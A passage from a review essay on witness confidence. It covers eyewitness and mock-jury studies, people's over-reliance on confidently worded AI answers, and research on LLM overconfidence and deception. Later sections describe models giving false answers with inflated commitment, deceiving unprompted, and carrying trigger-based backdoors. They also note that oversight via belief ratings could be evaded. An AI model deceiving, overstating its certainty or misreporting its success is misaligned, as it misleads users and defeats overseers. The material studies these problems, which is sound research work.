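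Half of the 128 people who judged the testimony saw the cross-examination, and half saw only the earlier questioning. Those who saw the cross-examination were no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. They had learned about the feedback but could not tell what each witness would have said without it. A juror could become more sceptical of all witnesses who had received feedback, but could tell the accurate ones from the mistaken ones only if they still differed in some way.

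Jurors may also fail to see why feedback matters. Helm and Chen cite a survey in which only half of 111 people called for jury service believed that things unrelated to accuracy can influence a witness's confidence, compared with 95% of experts in an earlier study. Jurors can easily see that a witness who was certain of the wrong time was overconfident, but to use evidence of feedback or early doubt, they have to believe that an honest person can become sure without remembering any better.

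### Jurors and confident liars

Most of these experiments concern honest witnesses. Tetterton and Warren (2005), in *Using Witness Confidence Can Impair the Ability to Detect Deception*, studied lying ones. They showed 41 students videos of four speakers. Other students had rated two of the speakers as confident and two as unconfident, and one speaker in each pair was lying. They then repeated the study with 217 students, varying whether the instructions mentioned confidence.

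The students detected lies no better than chance and rated confident testimony as more truthful. Very few said they had used confidence to decide, even among those the researchers had told to use it. Jurors may therefore be unable to say afterwards how much a witness's confidence swayed them.

Tetterton and Warren also found that students typically rated the false stories as more believable than the true ones. That result is hard to interpret because both liars in the first video were men and both truthful speakers were women. With only four speakers, the students may have been responding to the individuals or their sex. The finding that confident liars can be persuasive is more plausible because it agrees with the research on honest witnesses, but four speakers are too few to estimate how much a liar gains by sounding sure.

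### From mock trials to real juries

A mock juror's verdict sends nobody to prison, so participants may think less carefully than real jurors or convict more readily. Broughton and Leiter (2021), in *The naturalized epistemology approach to evidence*, defend using scientific research to evaluate rules of evidence, but take seriously the concern that jury simulations may not apply to real trials.

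Using students as mock jurors is probably a smaller problem than it seems, at least in studies of confidence. Students and experienced jurors gave confidence about the same weight in the robbery trial, and Garrett and colleagues found that it had a strong influence in a national sample.

The study materials may affect the results more. A transcript leaves out the witness's voice and face, and a short one makes each sentence unusually prominent. Dodson and Dobolyi asked participants to judge guilt "based on" the witness's expression of certainty, which practically told them to use it. Real jurors hear about confidence among days of other evidence, so it might influence them less. But they also watch the witness in person and may see her point at the defendant, which might make her confidence more influential.

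Most of these experiments also leave out deliberation. One juror who remembers that the witness was unsure at first could remind the other 11. But discussion could also magnify the influence of confidence. Suppose 12 people drawn at random from the robbery experiment took a first vote. If each had a 37% chance of favouring conviction, as with the 80% confident witness, a majority would favour it in about 11% of juries. If each had a 51% chance, as with the fully confident witness, a majority would favour it in about 41%. If the first majority usually prevailed, the difference of 14 percentage points between individual jurors would grow to about 30 points between juries.

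## Experiments on people who read confident AI answers

Mock jurors tend to believe a confident witness unless someone gives them a reason for doubt. People who read AI answers behave much the same way when the answers are confidently worded, but the results are mixed when the confidence is given as a number.

### Confidence in words

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Each participant saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia, with the model's answer and usually an explanation.

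The models had information about their own accuracy that didn't reach the readers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the researchers recorded these probabilities without showing them to anyone. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher probability 75 to 78% of the time. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

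Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. The choice of questions may have contributed. The researchers chose questions that ranged from low to high model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 55% of them right, so a reader used to better performance would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

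In a second experiment, the models' answers were worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers believed the "sure" answers most. They also believed answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and answers with no explanation least. Readers rated right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, so the extra text did not make them better judges.

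Both figures are close to chance partly because the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to how likely the model was to be right. They then reanalyzed only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In that subset, readers were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers than readers of the ordinary explanations. Matching the wording to that probability would therefore probably help, although the researchers did not test this on new readers.

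Few participants could check the exam answers from their own knowledge. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied 45 people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese, all of whom spoke both languages. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, half in each language, with only the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded openings about 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

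In a separate test on exam questions, the researchers measured how often models' strongly worded answers were wrong. In English, the error rate was 11% for GPT-4o and 38% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Multiplying this error rate by the readers' reliance rate gives the chance that a reader will rely on a wrong answer when the model sounds sure. That chance was about 7% for GPT-4o in English and 55% for Llama-3.1-8B in Japanese.

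These figures are rough because the two halves of the calculation come from different questions. Whether readers relied too much on the answers also depends on the model. Someone who trusts a strongly worded English answer from GPT-4o will be right 89% of the time, which may be good enough for a geography quiz. But the readers saw only the wording, and answers with the same wording from the smaller model were much less reliable.

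GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do. The extra hedging may not have protected readers, because bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, presumably because hedges are so common in Japanese that they signal less doubt.

Readers relied most on plain answers, such as "The answer is…", which mention no confidence. Models seldom mention their confidence unless someone asks. An AI system can thus gain trust by leaving out its doubts or by writing at length. A scoring rule that penalises overstated probabilities would miss both, because neither involves stating a probability. The systems in these experiments had nothing to gain from being believed, but readers also tend to prefer deceptive answers expressed with high commitment.

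### Confidence in numbers

A percentage is easier to check than a phrase, but people may not notice when it is somewhat too high. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) had 150 people use rain forecasts to decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity, and 175 others use repayment forecasts to decide on loans. Each participant saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. The forecasts came from a small neural network, not a chatbot. Some participants saw its raw percentages, while others saw percentages the researchers had calibrated. Calibration did not change how much people said they trusted the system or how closely their decisions followed it.

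Participants had little error to notice, because the raw rain forecasts were off by about 9 percentage points on average, roughly the size of the chance variation in 20 outcomes. The experiment therefore can't show how people would react to gross overconfidence. Participants did react to useless forecasts, trusting the system least when the researchers chose the outcomes at random.

A deliberate distortion had more effect than calibration. According to prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Nizri and colleagues used a standard formula for the probability *w* that people perceive when the stated probability is *p*:

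w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value fitted to Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79%. The researchers applied an approximate inverse to the calibrated forecasts, so a chance of around 80% appeared as 90% or more. Participants' decisions then correlated more strongly with the forecasts. Part of this gain may be statistical, since a wider spread of percentages alone can raise a correlation, as it does in eyewitness studies. The adjusted percentages, which people followed more closely, were also no longer calibrated. A developer could use this adjustment to help people act on good forecasts, but a deceptive system could also use it to get bad forecasts acted on.

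High confidence can also seem to make people agree less with an AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether short personal stories, for example about a car accident or an operation, were truthful. Some of the stories contained lies. Each came with a rating, from certain lie to certain truth, that supposedly came from an AI lie detector. The researchers had invented the ratings and made them right either 54% or 89% of the time. The more confident the detector's rating was, the further participants' own ratings were from it, especially when it indicated a lie.

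This measure exaggerates how much people rejected the AI. A participant who always moves halfway from the scale's midpoint of 0 to the AI's rating ends up 5 points away from a rating of 10 and 20 points away from a rating of 40. The gap grows with the AI's confidence even though she moves further towards its rating.

This explanation accounts less well for why participants resisted the AI's accusations more than its findings of honesty. On a 100-point scale, participants' ratings were on average 19 points more trusting than the AI's when it accused someone of lying, but only 5 points more suspicious when it judged the person truthful. Loconte and colleagues point out that people generally assume others are honest and that a false accusation has social consequences. Participants' reluctance to accept accusations made them less accurate. Given one true and one false story, people who used the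 better detector rated the true one as more truthful 76% of the time, while the detector alone did so 90% of the time.

### Experts with a track record to go on

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw its two AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer for points. The players' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%.

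The confidence scores contributed little to this improvement. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave when they revised an answer. Teams cited agreement with or between AIs in 55% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35% and confidence scores in 2%. Decisions based on confidence were right 52% of the time. The 52% figure probably rests on a few dozen decisions, but confidence also did little to predict whether teams switched to an AI's answer.

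Players had good reason to ignore the scores, because different people had built the agents and 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The scores may still have influenced players more than the reasons players gave suggest, as confidence seems to have done in Tetterton and Warren's study of lying witnesses.

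Teams learned more from watching what the agents got right and wrong. One agent interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to silence it for the rest of the game. When the two agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question also made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

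However, agreement could mislead teams. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Eyewitnesses respond similarly when they learn that another witness picked the same person.

### Why the results differ

| Study | How readers saw confidence | What they learned about accuracy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
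| Steyvers and colleagues | Wording and length | Nothing | Sure wording and longer text raised belief |
| Rathi and colleagues | Opening words | Nothing | Readers relied on 65% of strong openings |
| Nizri and colleagues | Percentage | The outcome of every case | Calibration made no difference |
| Loconte and colleagues | Position on a scale | The AI's overall accuracy | Ratings moved further from confident accusations |
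| Gor and colleagues | Percentage, with an explanation | Results during play | Scores rarely decided the answer |

Steyvers and colleagues found that people believe an answer more when it sounds surer. Nizri and colleagues found that a modest correction to a percentage did not change anything. Some of the conflict between these results disappears because the studies tested different questions, and both results can be true of the same reader.

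Feedback probably explains much of the rest. The trivia players could see which agents deserved trust, which gave them better evidence than a confidence score. Consistent with this explanation, Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust more than its confidence in individual predictions. The players also knew the subject, and a wrong answer lost their team a chance to score. Most of the other participants earned the same fee however well they judged, although those in the loan experiment could win or lose a few cents per decision. No experiment here varied wording, feedback, stakes and expertise separately, so nobody can say how much each contributes.

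Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is more like the readers who saw only words and got no feedback. So is a juror, who also gets no feedback. The language models in these studies are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that alone doesn't help readers find those that remain.

### Chatbots that question witnesses

An AI system's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgment. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this effect with 270 people. Koch writes in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) that participants' confidence in their own answers followed the AI's, and that this lasted after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a witness, this effect is a form of confidence inflation.

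Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested how a chatbot can affect a witness's memory. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The questions came in a written survey, from a chatbot with a fixed script, or from a chatbot that also used a language model to respond to each answer. A control group had no interview.

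| Interview | False memories, out of 5 | One week later | Initial confidence in false memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 | 0.84 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 | 0.81 |
| Responsive chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 | 1.02 |

The responsive chatbot had instructions to agree with witnesses and reinforce their answers. When a witness accepted the detail about the car, the chatbot said the answer was correct, added more about the car, and praised the witness's attention. This feedback, repeated question after question, resembles what Thompson got from the detective.

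The misleading questions themselves seem to have caused much of the rise in confidence, because the rise did not at first differ significantly among the three kinds of interview. A week later, people who had talked to the responsive chatbot were more confident in their false memories than those who had used the scripted one. Confidence in true memories stayed about the same in every group, at 2.1 to 2.3 on the same measure immediately afterwards. People were therefore still less confident in false memories than in true ones, but the difference had shrunk, which made confidence a less useful sign of accuracy.

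People who used the responsive chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as the control group at first, but less than twice as many a week later, because the control group's false memories nearly doubled. Chan and colleagues also built their chatbot to do harm, so its results show the risk of flattering interviewers but don't estimate the effect of AI interviews in general. A chatbot instructed to ask open questions and give no feedback might do better than a careless detective, and an experiment could compare it with a trained detective.

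### AI that rates a witness's statement

AI can also influence how much people trust a witness's confidence. It could help correct the bias that Dodson and Dobolyi found against confident witnesses who name a facial feature. University of Colorado Boulder's *How AI can enhance the accuracy of eyewitness identification* (2024) describes an experiment on this, led by the psychologist Lauren Kelso. The 1,010 participants judged identifications based on the witness's statement, and three of the four groups also saw an AI system's estimate of how likely the witness was to be right.

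The bias disappeared among participants who rated the AI as very useful and persisted among those who distrusted it. The researchers did not assign people to trust the AI, so the result doesn't prove that trust removed the bias. Some participants may have called the AI useful because it agreed with what they already thought. Palo Alto University's *AI and Eyewitness Testimony*, which quotes the research article at length, adds that the AI's estimates ranged only from 63% to 86% and that the identifications were confident and correct, so the experiment could not show whether AI advice helps people catch a confident mistake.

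*Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?* (Kelso, 2024) reports a second experiment in which people could, to some extent, tell correct identifications from incorrect ones without help. AI advice made them better at it when the witness cited a feature or said she recognised the person, but not when she said he looked familiar. Kelso, Dobolyi and colleagues (2025) published the general finding, that AI assistance improves people's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect identifications, in PNAS. This improvement is what studies of jurors call a gain in sensitivity, which few of the safeguards for human testimony have achieved.

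Other tools only estimate how confident the witness is. Police usually record confidence in words, while researchers usually study it in numbers. According to Penn Today, a University of Pennsylvania team trained a language model to connect the two. *Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing* reports that the model correctly sorted statements from 4,541 adult witnesses into high, medium or low confidence 71% of the time.

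Such tools depend on uncontaminated statements. *Understanding Verbal Confidence Statements*, a doctoral thesis, found that automated classifiers judged witnesses' accuracy about as well as people did, or better, but could overestimate it when the witnesses had received feedback. A classifier might have rated Thompson's identification as doubtful based on her first words but as reliable based on her answers to the detective's questions.

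### The missing jury experiment

No published experiment appears to have had mock jurors hear the same AI evidence stated at different levels of confidence and then reach a verdict. Loconte and colleagues come closest. They varied the AI's confidence and asked people to act as judges, but their participants rated short stories with no defendant, lawyers or verdict. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided the blame for harm involving an AI system. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), 136 adults tried to tell real evidence photographs from AI-generated ones. Neither of these two studies varied how sure an AI witness sounded.

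Existing research suggests two ways jurors might respond to a program's "95% match." They might treat it as they treat a confident eyewitness and give it more weight than anything else they hear. Or they might disregard the number, as the trivia players did, although those players had seen confident agents fail and most jurors would not have.

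## Tests of AI models: honest overconfidence and confident deception

How much a listener should discount an AI system's confidence depends on why that confidence is too high. The system may be a poor judge of its own answers, like an honest witness who is surer than she should be. Or it may present an answer as true that it would rate as probably false if asked. Researchers have measured overconfidence in language models for several years, but they began studying how confident models are when they deceive more recently.

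### Models that overrate their own answers

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same five tasks, including forecasting American football games, guessing what rough sketches depicted and answering obscure trivia questions. In three of the tasks, they asked participants to estimate their own scores before and after the main round. Participants weren't told during the round which answers were right, so the second estimate shows whether they noticed how well they were doing.

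| Task | Who answered | Right answers | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| 22 trivia questions | ChatGPT | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| 22 trivia questions | Gemini | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| 22 trivia questions | Claude Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
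| 22 trivia questions | Claude Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

Gemini recognised about one sketch out of 20 and then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to 14. ChatGPT also became more overconfident after the sketches. People lowered their estimates after both tasks, but this did not always make the estimates more accurate. After the trivia, they guessed that they had done worse than chance, when they had done slightly better.

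In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's announcement of the study, Bittel writes that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. That is a little too strong, since Claude Haiku lowered its estimate after this trivia task and after another one, and Claude Sonnet underestimated itself both times on this task.

Cash and colleagues also measured how well each speaker's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 is perfect.

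On the sketches, people scored 0.79, ChatGPT 0.76 and Gemini 0.74. Gemini's confidence was badly miscalibrated but still gave some information about which guesses were right, although its 0.74 is based on only 28 right guesses out of 600. On the trivia questions, people scored 0.50 and the chatbots between 0.48 and 0.65, so confidence was little help in identifying wrong answers.

Models of the same period did no better on professional exams. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model's stated confidence was typically above 80%, whether its answer was right or wrong. The probabilities the models assigned internally to their answers were more informative than their stated confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues also found.

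*Performance of the Large Language Models* covers 237 questions from China's nurse licensing exam. GPT-4o gave high confidence scores (8 or more) to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. A nurse who accepted only the high-confidence answers would have been right 71% of the time, compared with 70% for a nurse who accepted every answer.

### Why training may reward sounding sure

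Training may be partly responsible. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. If confident wording and long explanations sway them, as they did the readers Steyvers and colleagues studied, training will reward sounding certain regardless of accuracy. Shi and colleagues advise developers to check whether their training signals accidentally reward certainty in this way.

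Tests can push models in the same direction. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model scores best by always guessing. Shi and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a benchmark on which reasoning training made models 24% worse on average at declining questions that have no good answer. They also describe research by Barkan and colleagues in which every model overestimated its chance of completing a task, and became more overconfident as multi-step tasks went on. An agent's reports about its success on a long task may therefore be least reliable near the end, when the user most needs them.

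These findings are consistent with the argument about raters but don't test it directly. A direct test would compare the same model's calibration before and after training on people's preferences.

### Rare errors are hard to predict

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their answers can still be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they got credit only for being consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

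That drop is about what scattered errors would produce. A model with a 97% chance of being right each time would get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. If its errors had all been on a few questions it never got right, its consistency score would have stayed near 97%, and users could have learned which questions to avoid.

Kelly and colleagues report accuracy but not stated confidence, yet their results show how little calibration alone would help. One of the best models could say "97% sure" every time and be almost perfectly calibrated on these questions, but this wouldn't help a user find the wrong answers. Questions about what is visible in an image accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a model that stated lower confidence on those questions would give users a more useful warning.

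### Two questions about the same answer

An overconfident model believes its wrong answers, so it should report high belief in them, but a deceptive model might not. Asad and colleagues therefore asked models to rate each answer twice, once for commitment and once for belief.

Each scale had ten categories. Commitment ran from "barely defensible" to "fully committed defense", and belief from "almost certainly incorrect" to "almost certainly correct". The researchers converted the categories to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95. With commitment as c and belief as b, they defined the belief-commitment gap as

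gap = c − b

A positive gap means that the model rated its ability to defend an answer higher than its confidence that the answer was true. The prompt included a note that an answer can be easy to defend and still unlikely to be true, so models had some encouragement to give different ratings.

The main experiments used Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, which are small by current standards and open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The questions came from three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime supplied 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each, DeceptionBench supplied 300 scenarios with some pressure or motive to mislead, and MASK supplied 334 prompts about known facts and disinformation.

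Every question came with one of five instructions. The neutral instruction was just to answer, and the persuasive one was to give the answer the model believed correct as convincingly as possible. The other three were to give a false answer, either plainly, while seeming honest, or while seeming honest and expressing maximum certainty.

Another AI model, GPT-5-Nano, judged which answers were deceptive. It read the question, the tested model's written reasoning and answer, and the benchmark's reference answer, but not the two ratings. It was told to look for evidence that the tested model was trying to mislead someone, so ordinary mistakes did not count. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators. Three other AI judges agreed with it on 70 to 82% of a sample of answers but called fewer answers deceptive overall, so the true rates of deception may be lower than the ones below.

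### Falsehoods on request

The effect of the instructions is clearest in the ThoughtCrime results. Models were almost never deceptive there under the neutral instruction, so the first row describes honest answers and the other two describe deceptive ones. Each cell gives commitment, then belief.

| Instruction | Qwen | GPT-OSS | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.77, 0.89 | 0.68, 0.85 |
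| False answer that seems honest | 0.44, 0.07 | 0.46, 0.05 | 0.44, 0.11 |
| The same, with maximum certainty | 0.85, 0.05 | 0.66, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.09 |

When the models gave false answers on request, their reported belief fell almost to the bottom of the scale, but their commitment fell by only about a third to a half. Asking for maximum certainty then raised Qwen's commitment back to the level of its honest answers, while its belief stayed where it was. An overseer who saw only commitment could not have told Qwen's most emphatic lies from its honest answers. The request for certainty also raised commitment for the other two models, and this held on all three benchmarks, with average belief never moving by more than 0.035.

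The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. The maximum-certainty instruction told models to report "the highest confidence category" they could justify. The form labelled the commitment rating "Confidence" and the belief rating "Truth Confidence", so a model could have taken the instruction to apply only to the commitment rating. The experiment therefore shows that a simple request can inflate a model's commitment, but it is weaker evidence that a request aimed directly at the belief rating would not raise it.

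### Deception that the instructions did not ask for

Models also deceived under the neutral instruction. The judge found deception in 47% of Qwen's answers and 57% of GLM's on DeceptionBench, and in 27% of Qwen's and 22% of GLM's on MASK. Each cell again lists commitment, then belief.

| Benchmark and model | Deceptive answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench, Qwen | 0.56, 0.35 | 0.74, 0.81 |
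| DeceptionBench, GLM | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.63, 0.80 |
| MASK, Qwen | 0.46, 0.26 | 0.63, 0.71 |
| MASK, GLM | 0.57, 0.26 | 0.64, 0.75 |

Commitment exceeded belief for deceptive answers in every row of the table, and the reverse was true for the other answers. The persuasive instruction produced the same pattern. The gap was only 0.03 for GLM on DeceptionBench but reached 0.31 for GLM on MASK.

The models reported less commitment to deceptive answers than to honest ones in every comparison. Their belief in the deceptive answers fell further, which created a gap between reported commitment and belief. Similarly, a witness who says she is 60% sure of a story she thinks is probably false overstates her confidence, but by less than she could.

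The researchers' instruction did not call for a falsehood, but some of the scenarios did. In one DeceptionBench item, the model plays a salesperson who must describe a counterfeit luxury product so that customers believe it is authentic. Qwen recommended stressing the luxurious look without naming a brand, and rated its commitment at 0.75 and its belief at 0.05.

That example also raises a doubt about the belief scale. Qwen's answer was marketing advice, and it is unclear what it would mean for such advice to be "factually correct". Qwen may have chosen the lowest category because the advice was dishonest rather than because it contained a false statement.

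The pattern did not appear clearly in every model. DeepSeek-R1, an older and larger model, showed it strongly on MASK and barely on DeceptionBench. When not instructed to deceive, GPT-OSS did so in only 8 to 15% of its answers, and it usually reported high belief when it did. The newest model in the study, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, deceived in about 5% of its DeceptionBench answers and 31% of its neutral MASK answers, but too few of these came with usable ratings for a fair comparison. In the main text, Asad and colleagues cite this model in support of their finding, but in the appendix they treat its results as evidence for neither side.

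### Asking again without the instruction

A model told to answer falsely may report low belief in its answer simply to stay consistent with the instruction. To check for this, Asad and colleagues showed each model its own answer in a fresh conversation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. That conversation contained only the question and the answer, without the instruction, the reasoning or the earlier ratings.

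Under the neutral instruction, the models still mostly reported low belief in their false answers. Qwen and GLM gave their deceptive answers average ratings between 0.16 and 0.56, depending on the model and benchmark, and their other answers between 0.77 and 0.81. Qwen and GPT-OSS still put nearly all their requested false answers to ThoughtCrime questions in the lowest category. On the other two benchmarks, ratings of requested falsehoods usually rose under the neutral instruction, but to no more than 0.27.

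The order to lie did affect some of the original reports. When Qwen was told to lie but gave an answer that the judge did not consider deceptive, its average reported belief in the answer was between 0.06 and 0.57. In the fresh conversation, it rated the same answers between 0.47 and 0.94.

A second measure of confidence, the probability the model put on "True" when asked whether its answer was correct, gave a different result for GLM. GLM's deceptive answers scored between 0.57 and 0.89, far above the ratings it gave in words. Asad and colleagues consider the probability measure unreliable for GLM. They may be right, but they have no independent record of what GLM believes that could settle which measure is better.

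The fresh conversation also can't show how a model judged its answer while writing it, because the model could still see the answer and judge it as it would anyone else's. Researchers who examined the internal activity of Qwen and GPT-OSS had the same difficulty. They found a signal that distinguished deceptive answers when the models were judging them, but no good evidence that the signal was active while the models were writing them.

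### What readers see and what an overseer can ask

An ordinary reader sees the answer but not the belief rating. Asad and colleagues gave student volunteers pairs of deceptive answers to the same question, without the ratings, and asked which was more likely to influence their own thinking. In the 47 comparisons where the answers differed in commitment and the volunteer had a preference, volunteers chose the answer with higher commitment 37 times (78.7%). With so few comparisons, the true figure could plausibly be between 64% and 89%.

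The preference may not be due to commitment itself. Each pair had one answer from Qwen and one from a retrained version, and the two versions also differed in other ways, such as response length. In a separate test with 231 ratings, commitment had a correlation of only .32 with how confident an answer sounded to readers.

Readers in that test rated how confident the answers sounded, giving an average of 7.4 out of 10 to those they considered deceptive and 7.9 to the rest. Any doubt the models reported when asked directly barely showed in their answers.

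An overseer who can put an extra question to the model is better placed. AUROC works here as it did for right and wrong answers. Take one deceptive answer and one other answer at random, and it is the chance that the deceptive one came with lower belief. Using only answers given without an instruction to lie, the scores were:

| Model and benchmark | Warning based on low belief | Warning based on low commitment |
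|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Belief was the better warning sign in every case, and it also did better than the gap. Asad and colleagues report scores of up to 0.99 when they include answers the model gave after being told to lie, but those scores partly reflect detecting which instruction the model had received.

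Even a score of 0.88 would produce many false alarms where deception is rare. Suppose one answer in 100 is deceptive, and the belief ratings of deceptive and non-deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 80% of deceptive answers would then also flag about 20% of non-deceptive ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the overseer would have to review about 2,000 non-deceptive answers to find 80 deceptive ones.

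The scores may also overstate how well the method works, because the judge called an answer deceptive only if it found evidence of an attempt to mislead in the model's written reasoning. A model that writes "this is obviously false" before answering is likely both to attract the judge's attention and to report low belief. A model that deceives without writing anything incriminating might go undetected, and its belief ratings would then be counted with those of the honest answers.

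### False answers that models report as true

Low belief in an answer can warn of deception only if the model rates its false answers as false. Asad and colleagues tested this with backdoored models, which other researchers had trained to behave differently when the input contained a trigger. These models answered yes-or-no factual questions correctly unless the user's message included a woman's first name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp, in which case they gave the wrong answer.

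Six of the 12 backdoored models worked as intended and gave usable ratings. In five of these, low belief helped to identify the false answers, with AUROC between 0.62 and 0.85. It did not help in the sixth, a version of Qwen2.5-72B triggered by women's names, where belief averaged 0.87 for false answers and 0.89 for correct ones. Commitment did not separate them either. In a version of Gemma with the same trigger, belief averaged 0.84 for false answers but was higher for correct ones.

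These models may not be deceptive in the ordinary sense. They were not told to lie, and in their reasoning they usually treated the false answer as correct. For each of the six models, the AI judge found deception in at most a quarter of the false answers. Training may have changed what the models report as true, much as the detective's encouragement changed what Thompson thought she remembered. By the time of the trial, asking her how likely it was that Cotton had attacked her would have revealed nothing.

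The danger to a listener is the same. A developer who wanted people to accept a falsehood could train a model to state it with every sign of sincerity. The intent to deceive would be the developer's, and questions about the model's confidence would not reveal it.

### Whether models inflate their confidence unprompted

Shi and colleagues include strategic overconfidence in their classification of AI deception. A system can use it to make a statement more persuasive, and can use its opposite, strategic underconfidence, to avoid commitment or escape blame. They describe documented cases of several other kinds of strategic deception, such as false promises in the board game Diplomacy, but none of strategic overconfidence. Of the 50 benchmarks they surveyed, 13 concern what models report about their beliefs or uncertainty, and most of those test for errors that arise as a side effect of training.

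Two studies cited by Shi and colleagues give reason to expect that models might exaggerate their confidence to persuade people. Schoenegger and colleagues found that language models were more persuasive than people, in both truthful and deceptive settings, partly because they expressed more conviction. Williams and colleagues found that models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving well with others. Neither study establishes that a model has stated more confidence than it had in order to persuade someone.

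Asad and colleagues came closest to finding unprompted inflation when they retrained Qwen on about 22,000 scenarios, each paired with its unethical answer. The examples contained no statements of confidence and no instruction to deceive. On DeceptionBench and MASK, which were not used in the training, the retrained model's commitment under the neutral instruction was about 0.10 higher than before, while its average belief barely changed. Among questions that both versions answered deceptively, the share of answers with very high commitment rose from 5% to 40% on DeceptionBench and from 8% to 37% on MASK.

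The retrained model could still recognise deception. It labelled at least 95% of its own deceptive answers as deceptive when shown them one at a time. But when shown a deceptive and an honest answer to the same DeceptionBench question and asked which it would be more likely to give, it chose the deceptive one 74% of the time, up from 31% before the training.

This is a worrying side effect, but the average rise in commitment was across all of the model's answers, not just the deceptive ones. A model that becomes more emphatic about everything is not adjusting its confidence to influence a particular listener. Its behaviour looks more like the overconfidence that Cash and colleagues measured, with a different cause.

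The experiments show that these small models will overstate their commitment to a falsehood when told to, and that they can deceive without being explicitly told to while reporting doubt about what they say. They don't show that any model decided for itself to sound surer than it was. Asad and colleagues did not run the test that Shi and colleagues describe, which varies what a model stands to gain from deception. Their results for small models also don't rule out such behaviour in the strongest models, which are better at working out what a listener will find convincing.

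The belief ratings are also statements by the model, and they were informative in these experiments partly because they had no consequences for it. Asad and colleagues did not test models trained to manipulate the ratings or evade the judge. A model that gained from being believed would have the same reason to inflate its reported belief as to inflate its commitment.

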